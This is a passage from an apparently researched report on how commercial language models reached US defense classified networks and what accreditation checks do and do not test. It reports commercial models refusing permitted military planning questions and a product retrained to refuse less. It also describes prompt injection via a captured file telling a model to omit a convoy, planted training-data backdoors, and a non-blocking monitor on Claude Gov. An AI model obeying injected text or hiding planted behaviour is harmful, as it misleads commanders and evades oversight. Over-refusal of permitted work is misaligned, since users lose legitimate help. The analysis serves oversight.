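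This goes further than Palantir's announcement about Claude because an employee of the supplier claimed that the model had actual users, but it is still one company's account of its own product. Tadross did not say whether those users were relying on the model for real operations or trying it in exercises, and he did not say that it had been authorized for any particular mission. Scale AI also said that Defense Llama was "available for integration" into command systems and intelligence tools, which means only that a customer could connect it to them.

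Tadross said Scale AI had changed the model because commercial developers train their models to decline many questions about warfare. The models kept declining even after engineers had installed them on classified networks for approved users. He said an officer running an exercise might ask for a plan, get advice to seek a diplomatic solution, and shut the laptop in frustration.

Scale AI used two training methods to reduce these refusals. It first used supervised fine-tuning, which continued Llama's training on example questions with suitable answers. The material included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Scale AI then used human feedback, in which people indicate the kind of response they would have preferred, and drew on the intelligence community's writing guides to give the model a more formal tone.

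In a demonstration for the reporter, Tadross put the same questions to Defense Llama and to an unnamed commercial model. One question was which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a nearby civilian building. Defense Llama gave a long answer that covered the target's hardness, its distance from civilians, the surroundings and the time available. The commercial model returned an apology instead of an answer. It also declined to describe the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, while Defense Llama produced several paragraphs on missiles, cyber warfare and armed groups.

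The demonstration clearly showed the difference in willingness to answer, but a willing model can still give bad answers. Tadross said the reply about Iran matched what Iran had done. The article reports no check of the munition advice. Checking it would require weapons specialists and many more questions. Scale AI said in *Defense Llama* (2024) that its training enabled the model to answer accurately, but it published no test results to support this.

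### Weights anyone can download and weights a developer licenses

Scale AI could retrain Llama because Meta publishes the model's weights. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and licenses the model to customers and partners. This difference affects who can change a model on a classified network and who can stop supplying it.

A contractor can download Llama's files, alter them and carry them into a closed network. It can keep a version that its users like for as long as it wants, even if Meta later regrets the decision or loses interest in defense work. It can also move the model to another host that has suitable computers and the necessary approvals. A military organization that worries about depending on one developer has good reason to prefer this arrangement.

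The contractor also takes on work that a developer would otherwise do. If Meta releases a better Llama, Scale AI has to repeat the fine-tuning and check that the new version behaves as its users expect before installing it as Defense Llama. Retraining a model to answer questions about munitions may also change how it responds to other subjects, and Meta's tests of the original would not reveal that. With Claude, Anthropic trains each version and decides what it should refuse, and the customer's host only has to install it, but the customer has to accept Anthropic's terms and rely on Anthropic for new versions.

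A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. Meta called the Chinese researchers' use of Llama "unauthorized" and said their version was outdated, but it could not take back their copy. Anthropic can choose its partners and put restrictions in their contracts, but once Claude is running on a closed network, Anthropic also depends on others to comply. Its advantage over Meta is greatest before installation, when it can still refuse to supply the model.

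Licensed models can also allow some modification. When Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud in 2024, it said government users would be able to fine-tune the model and add their own data. They would use Microsoft's tools and could not take the weights elsewhere.

Llama needs the same approval as Claude to run on SIPRNet, and some accredited clouds can host both proprietary and open models. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (January 2025) announced the authorization of two services in its Top Secret cloud. One provides OpenAI's models, and the other, Azure Machine Learning, lets customers run open models or bring their own.

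### Whether Anthropic was first

In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its chief executive said it was the first "frontier AI company" (a developer of the most capable models) to deploy its models in the US government's classified networks (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The next day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* repeated the claim and added that the company had supported American warfighters since June 2024.

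Microsoft had announced a similar deployment in May 2024. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the company had placed a model based on GPT-4 in a cloud cut off from the internet, on a network that only the US government could reach. Microsoft had worked on the system for 18 months. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, said the model was already answering questions and could write code, and that about 10,000 people could in theory have access.

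In May 2024, GPT-4 was running in a Top Secret cloud but was not yet accredited for Top Secret work. Pentagon officials would be able to use it only after the intelligence community had tested and accredited it, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). Chappell would not predict a date because the government controlled the process.

That August, Palantir and Microsoft announced that Palantir would bring its products, including AIP, to Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds and would be an early adopter there of Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models. The companies said availability depended on government authorization and accreditation. Sankar described Palantir as the first industry partner to deploy Azure OpenAI in classified environments, and three months later he described it as the first to bring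 Claude to them.

Azure OpenAI gained authorization at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 in September 2024, for Top Secret work in January 2025, and at IL6 in early February 2025, according to Microsoft's announcements. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) described Palantir as an early adopter of the service in the Secret and Top Secret clouds.

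Going by these dates, GPT-4 was running in a classified cloud about six months before Claude appeared in AIP. But Claude was available in an environment accredited for Secret data about three months before Azure OpenAI was authorized at that level. Anthropic's claim is therefore reasonable if "deploy" means making a model available in an accredited environment, but much weaker if it means installing a model and having it answer questions.

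Microsoft deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 on a classified network, and Amazon and Palantir ran the environment that held Claude. Anthropic could also argue that OpenAI had not deployed the model itself, but the same reasoning would disqualify Anthropic.

Anthropic's date of June 2024 is when it announced Claude's arrival in Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence community. It did not say at what classification level customers could run the models, or that any had done so. If Claude was already on a classified network through Amazon, Sankar's claim in November that Palantir was the first partner to bring Claude to a classified network needs qualification. He may not have counted Amazon, or the June offering may not yet have been running on a classified network. Even the June date falls after Microsoft's announcement in May.

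Scale AI had an earlier claim than either company. In May 2023 it announced that it was deploying the first language model on a classified network, for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*. An undated preview copy of Scale AI's page for Donovan lists SIPRNet and names Command, from the Canadian developer Cohere, as its language model. If the page describes the 2023 system, the accuracy of Anthropic's claim depends partly on whether Cohere counts as a frontier developer. Defense Llama also complicates Anthropic's claim, because Scale AI's users had access to it by the time Palantir announced Claude's arrival, and Meta would certainly have called itself a frontier developer.

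These dates don't show whose model the military used most. In its March 2026 lawsuit against the government, Anthropic wrote that Claude was "reportedly" the most widely used frontier model at the Pentagon and the only one on its classified systems. Azure OpenAI had by then been authorized at IL6 for about a year. If Anthropic was right, the Pentagon had an approved way to run OpenAI's models on Secret data all that time but did not put one on its classified systems.

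## What the security assessment checks and what it leaves out about a model's behavior

The IL6 assessments of Azure OpenAI and the Palantir service that holds Claude used much the same list of security controls. Most come from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the 2020 edition of Special Publication 800-53, which sorts them into 20 families, such as access control and incident response.

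Some controls leave a detail for the organization to fill in, such as how long to keep audit records, and an assessor judges the safeguard against the completed control. An organization can make a control much stricter this way, but the assessor has no reason to test for something that neither NIST nor the organization has written down.

The Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) divides an AI system into the model and the "infrastructure layer" that runs it, and suggests controls for each. Only the infrastructure layer needs an authority to operate. The model goes through a lighter procedure called Assess Only, and the results go into the file for the system around it. This is consistent with what happened in 2024, when the companies announced no separate authorization for Claude. The department added the controls for assessing models in the guide's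 second version, in July 2025, eight months after Claude entered Palantir's AIP.

### What an assessor examines

An assessor tests access control by comparing the list of accounts with the list of people who should have them, and by trying to open records with an account that lacks permission. An application such as AIP may reach the organization's records through its own account, so the assessor also checks which records that account can open. A pass shows who can query the model and which records the application can give it, but not that the model will withhold any of them. Once a passage is in the model's input, the model may repeat it to whoever asked, so the application has to withhold records the user may not see before the model receives them.

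A summary can also be more sensitive than the reports it draws on. Ten unremarkable supply reports may together reveal where a brigade is going. DoD therefore recommends that system owners review what an AI system produces, at least at every reauthorization, and consider whether the system needs a different security category. Here the assessment examines the model's output, but only to decide how much protection that output needs.

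For audit logging, the assessor checks sample records to confirm that they identify the user, the time and the event, and that ordinary users cannot alter them. The organization decides what to record, and may save every question and answer in full or only note that a request took place. A pass shows that an investigator could later reconstruct what happened, in as much detail as the organization chose to keep. Log reviewers usually look for misuse, such as a clerk downloading hundreds of files overnight, rather than wrong answers.

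Configuration management checks whether the running system matches its approved description, or baseline. For a hosted model, the baseline could include the version, the standing instructions that the application adds to every question, and the setting that controls how random the word choice is. A pass shows that the approved version is running with the approved settings. If the organization left the standing instructions out of the baseline, someone could rewrite them and change nearly every answer, and the system would still match the baseline.

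"Integrity" here means only that software or information hasn't been changed without authorization, so a document can pass these checks and still be wrong. Control SI-7 requires tools that detect such "unauthorized changes." One method NIST names is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If anyone alters even one of the billions of numbers in a model's weights, the fingerprint no longer matches. A pass is strong evidence that the Claude on Amazon's computers is the one Anthropic delivered, but it doesn't show how well Anthropic trained it.

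The assessor examines the supply chain by reading contracts, supplier reviews and records of origin. DoD wants the file to include the model's source, its "training background" and the results of security scans. A pass shows that the organization knows whose model it has and has looked into the supplier. How much it learns about the training depends on what the developer will disclose. Defense Llama has a longer supply chain than Claude because Meta trained the original model and Scale AI retrained it. Defense Llama's fingerprint will not match that of Meta's files, so a customer has to trust Scale AI's record of the changes.

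For incident response, the assessor reads the plan, checks who has had the training, and may ask about the last exercise. A pass shows that the staff are prepared for a break-in or a spill of classified data, but it shows almost nothing about the model.

### A summary that puts a unit in the wrong place

Suppose a sergeant at a brigade headquarters asks a language model on the Secret network to summarize eleven overnight reports. According to the ninth, an enemy artillery battery left a quarry at midnight and reached a rail yard by four, after which an engineer company moved into the quarry. The model's summary puts the battery still in the quarry, and the sergeant copies that line into the morning briefing.

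The access checks pass because the sergeant has a Secret clearance, a valid account and permission to read all eleven reports, and the application gave the model nothing else.

The logging also works. The record includes the sergeant's name, the time, the model's version, the list of reports and the result, which is "success" because the application received a complete answer. Even if the log includes the full text, nothing distinguishes this request from the forty others that morning.

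The integrity checks compare fingerprints to confirm that the weights match the copy the developer delivered, the ninth report matches what the patrol filed, and the summary on the sergeant's screen matches what the model produced. The wrong location passes these checks because nobody changed anything without permission.

Under another control, SI-15, an organization validates a program's output "to ensure that the information is consistent with the expected content." NIST's example is a database attack in which a hostile query makes a program return results that it should not. A filter built for that purpose would screen for stray material, and the summary contains none. The brigade could write a stricter rule that rejects any summary naming a place missing from the reports. This would catch an invented location but miss the sergeant's error, because the quarry is in the ninth report.

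At noon a drone flies over the quarry and finds bulldozers. An investigator can now use the brigade's controls to find the cause of the mistake, checking the log to confirm that the model received the right report and the fingerprints to rule out tampering with the report or the weights. The investigator can conclude fairly quickly that the model misread a correct source. But the brigade learned of the mistake from the drone, not from its controls. If its incident plan covers only break-ins, spills and outages, the sergeant may not have a form for reporting the mistake.

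### Properties that the controls do not measure

NIST's catalog contains a control on accuracy, SI-18, under which an organization checks personal information for accuracy, relevance, timeliness and completeness, and corrects or deletes what is wrong. The neighboring controls on integrity contain nothing similar for other kinds of facts, so SI-18 protects the accuracy of the sergeant's home address but not of the battery's location.

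Accuracy can also vary from one attempt to the next. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the sergeant might ask again and get the rail yard. SI-10(3), an extension of the control on inputs, requires the organization to verify that a system behaves "in a predictable and documented manner," and DoD lists it for models in use. But it applies only to invalid inputs, and the eleven reports were valid. Another control, SI-13, deals with how long components run before they fail. NIST describes this as mainly a matter of reliability and limits the control to components that provide security.

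Refusals are harder to classify. When Scale AI demonstrated Defense Llama in 2024, the commercial model shown beside it apologized and refused to answer a question about munitions. Software that monitors outages would have counted that model as available because it was running and replying. But DoD's glossary defines availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information," so an officer whose questions are all refused could fairly claim that the model is unavailable. On that basis, a customer could include a limit on refusals in its requirements. NIST's controls on failure cover events such as lost connections and broken parts.

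An attacker can also hide instructions in a document, which engineers call prompt injection. A captured file might contain an instruction for any model that reads it to leave a certain convoy out of the summary. NIST's measure against injection, SI-10(6), describes an older form of the problem. A database program can keep commands apart from data, so that a hostile entry in a name field never runs as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the documents as one stretch of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but training does not separate them as firmly as a database program can. An assessor can confirm that the application checks each file's format and length, but the hidden instruction will pass those checks because it is an ordinary English sentence.

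Existing controls still help somewhat. DoD lists injection among the threats to AI systems in use, so an assessor who follows the guide would at least raise it. NIST also suggests accepting inputs only from trusted sources. That would work much better for an office that reads its own maintenance manuals than for an intelligence unit, which reads a lot of material written by its adversaries. Access control limits the damage, since a model that can only write summaries cannot send a file, even if a document contains instructions to do so.

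Behavior planted during training is the hardest of these problems for an assessor. The DoD guide describes how an attacker with access to the training data could add or relabel examples to give the model a hidden weakness that a particular input later activates. It warns that such weaknesses "may not be easily detectable." A fingerprint can't reveal them, because the developer takes it after training, when the planted behavior is already in the weights. A scan may find a malicious program in the model's files, but planted behavior exists only as a pattern among billions of numbers. The difficulty of examining a model's internal workings also came up in the 2026 litigation over Claude.

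DoD's main remedies, securing the training environment and choosing the data carefully, make sense for a model that the department trains itself. Anthropic trains Claude, so the department has to rely on what it can learn about the supplier. The guide adds that testing under realistic conditions is needed to make sure organizations have dealt with supply chain threats.

An organization that wants evidence on any of these properties could probably use SA-11, the control on developer testing. It would have to supply the questions, correct answers and pass mark, because the standard control does not include them.

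### When a new version arrives

The catalog also covers changes to an approved system. Before installing a new version of a model, the organization should analyze how it might affect security (control CM-4) and keep the previous configuration so that it can go back. The next steps depend largely on whether the change is significant. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* gives NIST's definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system."

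Suppose engineers replace the Claude model in AIP with a new version that runs on the same computers, behind the same logins, and receives the same data. An official could reasonably find that the security posture has not changed, even if the new version refuses questions the old one answered and confuses units the old one distinguished. New login software that no user notices might well count as a significant change.

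Under the Defense Department's guide, the new model goes through the Assess Only procedure. Staff scan it for weaknesses and add its source, training background and security test results to the system's file. According to DoD, adding models to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization." The authorizing official makes the final decision and should make a new one if the system's risk changes. The guide calls for retesting a model after staff repair the software around it, in case the repair has harmed how the model works, but it does not prescribe comparing the new version's answers with the old one's.

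DISA reviews significant changes to defense clouds in advance for their effect on security, but FedRAMP has moved away from advance approval. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), published in February, announced that cloud companies would no longer need permission to improve their services just because they had a government customer. It called the old requirement one of the largest historical reasons for building separate government versions of cloud services. Under the new rules, set out in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the company sorts each change into a category and usually only notifies its customers.

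| Type of change | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary repairs and improvements; FedRAMP gives no example specific to AI | Nothing beyond keeping a record of how it classified the change |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as training on it | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days of finishing and of completing the checks |
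| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different class | Get a new assessment |

FedRAMP distinguishes between the two AI examples by what happens to the data. A new model that gives quite different answers is an adaptive change as long as the data isn't sent anywhere new. A federal office could therefore use it for two weeks before the company had to tell anyone. The company might even class a small retraining as routine, which requires no notice, because that category includes normal improvements made in a regular development cycle.

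For an adaptive change, the company verifies that existing functions still work and that the configuration is secure. Its notice must describe the effect on customers and analyze the impact on security or the business. The company could use the notice to warn that summaries will be shorter or refusals more frequent, but FedRAMP does not require it to.

The change can help security, because a company that doesn't have to wait for permission can improve its government service as soon as its commercial one, but it shifts the risk to the agencies. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, written for an earlier pilot, states that officials who authorize a service "are expected to account for the risk" of later changes. They would have to do this before knowing what the next model is like.

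As of late 2026, services seeking certification through FedRAMP's newer 20x route must follow these rules. Services certified by the older method become subject to them on January 1, 2027, and have until June 1 to comply.

Users on a closed network face this problem less often, and a brigade may work with the same model for months and learn its faults. But the replacement may be several versions ahead, and some of what the staff know will no longer apply.

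### Efforts to fit the controls to AI

NIST has been preparing "overlays," which are ready-made selections of controls with guidance for a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, they will cover generative AI (which includes language models), predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. An overlay could include instructions for applying an existing control to a model, such as what input validation means when the input is a long report.

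Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST hoped to release the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it presented an annotated outline at a workshop (NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2026), and it took comments until mid-February. The outline covered the general method and predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts which truck will break down. At the end of May the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), still listed no finished overlay. The only publication it listed was a March 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning. NIST may have issued drafts since then. Organizations will be able to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. Because the overlays consist of cybersecurity controls, they may do little about mistakes a model makes when no one is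 attacking it.

The Defense Department's guide is further along, at least formally. The DoD CIO still listed it in July 2026, under the department's newer name. But it is guidance, and each organization chooses which of the listed controls are suitable and feasible. The department does not apply it retroactively, though it wants organizations to use it when they review existing systems each year and when they upgrade them.

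The DoD guide lists 23 threats to AI systems in use, most of them attacks, such as stealing the model, flooding it with junk data or running up its costs. It also names bias, drift and gradual loss of quality as threats to the model, and calls performance monitoring "of utmost importance." But it sets no minimum performance thresholds, and says the department's chief AI office and the system owners "will likely need" to set them. The guide also states that there is no single answer to how much evidence is sufficient, even for security.

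The broader replacement for the department's authorization framework does not obviously fill this gap. The Department of War (2025) promised that the new framework would deliver "real-time cyber defense." That might catch an intruder in the brigade's network within minutes, but there is no reason to expect it to detect the battery in the quarry.

### Who should judge the answers

Defenders of the procedure would reply that it was never meant to judge a model's answers. This fits the objectives NIST gives for the catalog, which are to make systems harder to penetrate, limit the damage from attacks, help systems survive, and protect privacy. The Defense Department also writes that "authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance," although the results of performance tests "should inform risk decisions." On this view, judging the answers is the job of the mission owner, the military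 organization that uses the system for its own work.

Dividing the work this way makes sense because a network security specialist can tell whether an intruder could reach the brigade's reports, but has no particular skill in interpreting them. The department treats people similarly. A Secret clearance means the government is willing to trust an analyst with Secret documents, and the analyst's commander finds out separately whether the analyst can read a map.

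The right standard also depends on the use. A model that finds the correct page of a repair manual nineteen times out of twenty could save a mechanic hours, because the mechanic will notice a wrong page. The same error rate would be alarming in a summary of artillery positions. Any score DISA required would be too strict for some customers and too lax for others. A general pass mark might even do harm if commanders took it to mean that somebody had already tested the model for their purpose.

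The department's guide calls for "rigorous" testing during a model's development to make sure that its performance falls within accepted limits, and says the results should go in the authorization file. An official who signs without looking at those results is neglecting the department's own advice, and the brigade would have little reason to blame the control catalog.

The guide explains convincingly what accreditation is for, but is less convincing as an assurance that someone will do the rest. For performance standards, it refers readers to the department's Responsible AI Toolkit and to individual organizations' uses of AI. A companion document, DoD's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*, describes itself as voluntary. An organization short of time can complete the mandatory security work, get its signature and put off the rest without affecting how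 well the system runs on the first day.

A mission owner also knows less about a commercial model than the defenders assume. If an ordinary database returns a wrong location, the owner can inspect the query and correct it. Claude's developer, however, holds the training data and the results of most earlier tests, so the owner can learn how the model behaves mainly by trying it. The brigade would have to collect a few hundred old reports in which the positions are known, run each through the model several times, count the errors, and repeat the test for each new version. It would learn much more about its own risk this way than from IL6 accreditation, but it would need people with time to do the testing.

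## 2025: a Claude application for federal staff, government versions of models and direct contracts

In 2025, mission owners had more models to evaluate than a year earlier and more ways to get them. Anthropic brought its chat application to Palantir's hosting service and built separate models for classified work. The Pentagon signed agreements directly with four developers, and Amazon won approval to run Claude and Llama for defense customers without Palantir.

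### The Claude application joins FedStart

On April 17, 2025, Palantir announced that Anthropic would offer Claude for Enterprise, its chat application for businesses, through FedStart. The companies were aiming for FedRAMP High and IL5, and expected to start offering the application to "millions of federal government employees" in the following months.

In the 2024 arrangement, an analyst working on Secret data used Palantir's AIP, which passed the analyst's questions to Claude. With the new application, a budget officer at a civilian agency could use Claude directly but could not enter classified information. Amazon's computers ran the models at IL6, while Google Cloud would host the new application. Palantir said the application could still use models on either Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

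In *Google Public Sector and Palantir collaborate to bring Google Cloud to FedStart*, Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, wrote that Anthropic was the first outside company to use FedStart on Google's computers. Palmer contrasted the arrangement with "legacy GovClouds," the separate data centers that some cloud companies keep for government customers. The contrast was partly advertising, since Google's competitor Amazon sells a GovCloud. Google intended to certify all its US infrastructure at IL5, so that agencies would get the same features as businesses.

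Anthropic also promised federal staff "parity with the commercial experience," but according to its *Claude for government*, the application still had no web or mobile version in November 2026 and did not match the business product in every feature.

FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* reported that Anthropic had shown interest in getting its own FedRAMP authorization but was relying on other companies' authorizations in the meantime. Nineteen months later, Anthropic was still seeking a FedRAMP Moderate authorization for Claude Enterprise and had no date to give.

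### When it became available, and at what level

By August 12, about four months after the agreement, Anthropic was offering the application as Claude for Government. According to Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025), executive agencies, Congress and the federal courts could get a year's access for $1, at the FedRAMP High security level. It is unclear when the first agency began using it.

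Claude for Government has no entry in FedRAMP's catalog, so the catalog does not establish the date. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026) explains that Palantir holds the authorization through its PFCS Supporting Services and that the firm Schellman did the assessment. FedRAMP certified those services in November 2024, five months before Anthropic joined FedStart, so the date in the listing is from before Claude was included.

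The application has apparently never reached IL5. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote that neither Claude for Government nor Vertex AI was an IL5 environment. Vertex AI is probably the reason, since Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government* (2026) states that the application sends every question there. Palantir had mentioned an alternative, Bedrock, which had IL5 approval.

This is a serious limit for the Pentagon, because a FedRAMP High authorization automatically gives a service only Impact Level 2. Unless DISA approved the application at a higher level, which Anthropic does not claim, an Army office could use it to draft a press release but not to summarize a soldier's medical file. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* suggests that the company was piloting the application on a classified network by late August 2025, and the company still listed a classified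 pilot in November 2026.

An office with IL5 data could go through Amazon instead. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), dated May 23, covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, Claude 3 Haiku, and two sizes of Llama 3. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) followed on June 11. Palantir had already brought models from the same Claude generations into AIP the previous November, so this approval widened access to Claude but didn't give defense users anything newer.

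The Amazon and FedStart routes also handle new models differently. Anthropic says AWS authorizes each model separately in GovCloud. In Claude for Government, a new model usually appears in users' list of models within two days of its commercial release, with "no separate FedRAMP audit per model." An agency that wants advance notice has to arrange it with Anthropic. Under Amazon's slower method, an agency knows which models it may use, but not whether a new one answers differently.

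Anthropic has described these authorizations in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In August 2025 it wrote that its models in Claude for Government were "certified for FedRAMP High." Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* (2026) states that FedRAMP and the Impact Levels certify cloud services, and that AI models are "software components, not cloud services." The second description fits the procedure better, and a reader of the first could easily conclude that an assessor had examined Claude itself.

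### Claude Gov and what Anthropic changed

Anthropic uses a similar name, Claude Gov, for a separate set of models for national security agencies that work in classified environments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) uses that name for both. It describes the August offer to all three branches as an offer of Claude Gov, although Anthropic had offered Claude for Government.

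Anthropic announced the models on June 6, 2025, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), and said agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. The court found it undisputed that the Defense Department had used Claude Gov since March, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. It did not name the partners in that finding. By late August Anthropic was listing the models on Amazon Bedrock for classified environments, so an agency could get them without Palantir.

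According to Anthropic, the models are better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, working in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data. They also "refuse less when engaging with classified information." There is some reason for a commercial model to refuse a document marked Secret, since a member of the public who pastes one into a chat window has probably obtained it improperly. But nearly every document on a Secret network carries that marking, so a model that refused them would be useless there.

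The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. Questions about a dangerous disease may look much the same whether they come from an epidemiologist or somebody planning an attack. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to change what the model would do for the CDC, and the court found no sign in the record that the agency was unhappy with the result.

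Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quoted Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, as saying the company built the models from customers' "real-world feedback." Anthropic did not disclose which Claude models it started from, whether it retrained them or only changed their standing instructions, or how much less often they refuse requests. It published no scores for the improvements. Scale AI had at least shown a reporter its Defense Llama answering questions beside a commercial model.

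Anthropic said that Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. This is somewhat reassuring, but such tests often count refusals of dangerous requests as successes, and Anthropic had deliberately made these models refuse less. Without the test results, an outsider cannot tell whether the models refuse less only when handling documents marked as classified or are also more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as making a nerve agent.

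Claude Gov has weaker monitoring than the commercial model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial model can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything or affect the model's behavior. Anthropic cannot see the scores. Presumably the agency or its host can, though it is unclear whether anybody reads them.

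Anthropic also loosened its contract terms. In 2024 it had made an exception for foreign intelligence analysis. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over in 2026.

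### The Pentagon's agreements with four developers

OpenAI was the first of the four to announce an agreement. On June 16, 2025, it launched a government initiative (OpenAI, 2025), and the same day it and the Pentagon disclosed a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's notice, quoted in CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Awards $200 mn AI Contract to OpenAI* (2025), called for prototypes "in both warfighting and enterprise domains." But OpenAI's description of the one-year pilot, in insideHPC's *OpenAI Wins $200M Contract Targeting Defense Department Efficiency* (2025), emphasized health care for service members, data on purchasing programs, and cyber defense. PhoneArena's *The Pentagon wants smarter tools, so it called ChatGPT's creator* reported that OpenAI also said all uses had to follow its own policies.

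On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the company behind the Grok models. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) likewise described xAI's contract as worth "up to" that amount. The four agreements could therefore cost up to $800 million in total, though actual payments could be far smaller. OpenAI's award was presumably the June contract, since Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) had named the same office as the buyer.

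The Pentagon wanted "agentic AI workflows" and named intelligence, warfighting and business systems as places to use them. It did not publish a list of products to be delivered.

Anthropic said its contract was a two-year "other transaction agreement," which lets the Pentagon pay for prototypes outside many of the usual procurement rules. The company would help find promising uses and build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data." It would also work with defense experts on how adversaries might misuse AI, and exchange performance data and feedback from operations with the department.

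Fine-tuning on the department's data, unlike ordinary use, changes a model's weights, and the changed weights may retain pieces of the data. If that data were Secret, the department would probably have to protect the resulting files as Secret too. The exchange of performance data could help Anthropic learn how its models perform on closed networks, where it cannot observe them in use. Anthropic did not say what the two sides would measure or whether they would publish any of the results.

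Palantir was not a party to any of these agreements, but defense staff could still use models through its software. In the same announcement, CDAO said it was providing models inside Advana, the department's data analysis platform, and Palantir's Maven Smart System. The combatant commands and the Joint Staff could also use an Army workspace that ran on Ask Sage's software. The office did not say which developers' models were in each system.

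A direct agreement also does not give a company an accredited place to run its model. OpenAI could use Microsoft's classified clouds, and Google had its own cloud for unclassified work. Anthropic could work through Amazon and Palantir. After 18 months of vetting by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, it had also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance that allowed it to support classified projects itself. The July announcement did not specify an Impact Level or network for any of the four.

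The agreements may have given the other three companies little access to classified networks at first. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed almost eight months later, states that Claude was still the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. If that is correct, awards of the same size had led to very different levels of access.

### Llama's spread

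Meta's models spread mainly through companies that built their own products on them. In September 2025 Meta wrote that "dozens" of organizations were using Llama for military and intelligence work. Its examples included a chat system for special operations forces and a language model for laptops. It said Amazon and the data company Snowflake were widening the armed forces' access to Llama in "highly sensitive environments and networks," but it did not identify the networks or give an Impact Level. Amazon's approval in May remains better evidence of the level at which Llama was available, and it goes only up to IL5. Meta's examples did not include Palantir, one of its partners in 2024.

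The start-up Legion Intelligence developed SOFChat, the special operations system, with US Special Operations Command. Meta described it as the command's first organization-wide generative AI platform and said it let staff write intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster. Meta did not explain how these speeds were measured, and any time analysts spend checking the reports would reduce the time saved.

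Another company, EdgeRunner AI, had built a Llama-based model that runs offline on an ordinary laptop. Meta suggested that soldiers could use it to translate, calculate food and water needs, or find a safe place to land an aircraft. Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, companies can build such products without Meta or Palantir hosting them. But a unit relying on such a laptop would have no central service to correct faults, which would matter much more when choosing a landing site than when translating.

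Lockheed Martin's engineers used Llama to build a "virtual subject-matter expert" for flight simulation, which explained the government's Joint Simulation Environment and helped them write code for it. Meta said this helped most where the engineers had little previous experience. Engineers new to an area would also have been the least able to spot a wrong explanation, although they could run the code to see whether it worked.

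### Other developers' models in AIP

Palantir has never tied AIP to a single developer. Palantir's undated *AIP architecture* lists OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Claude, Grok and Llama as models that customers can access. Palantir says its infrastructure prevents outside providers from retaining customers' data and developers from training on it.

The models a customer can use depend on its Impact Level. The 2026 version of Palantir's *Supported LLMs* has columns for Levels 2, 4 and 5 but not Level 6, so it does not show which models run on Secret networks. It lists an experimental Grok 4.6 at all three levels, through Amazon's GovCloud. Defense contractors can use Google's Gemma 4 models at what Palantir calls IL4, but the Defense Department cannot. Palantir lists another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Live, for both. Palantir (2026) announced on July 30 that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was available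 at Levels 2 and 4. These entries show how wide the choice had become by 2026, but they do not establish which models defense customers could use in 2025.

### Models and routes to the end of 2025

In the table, "announced" means a company or agency said a model was or would be available. "Authorized" means the host or developer reported that the service running the model was authorized. "Reported in use" means someone said people were using the model, with or without independent evidence.

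| Date | Model | Route | Level | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
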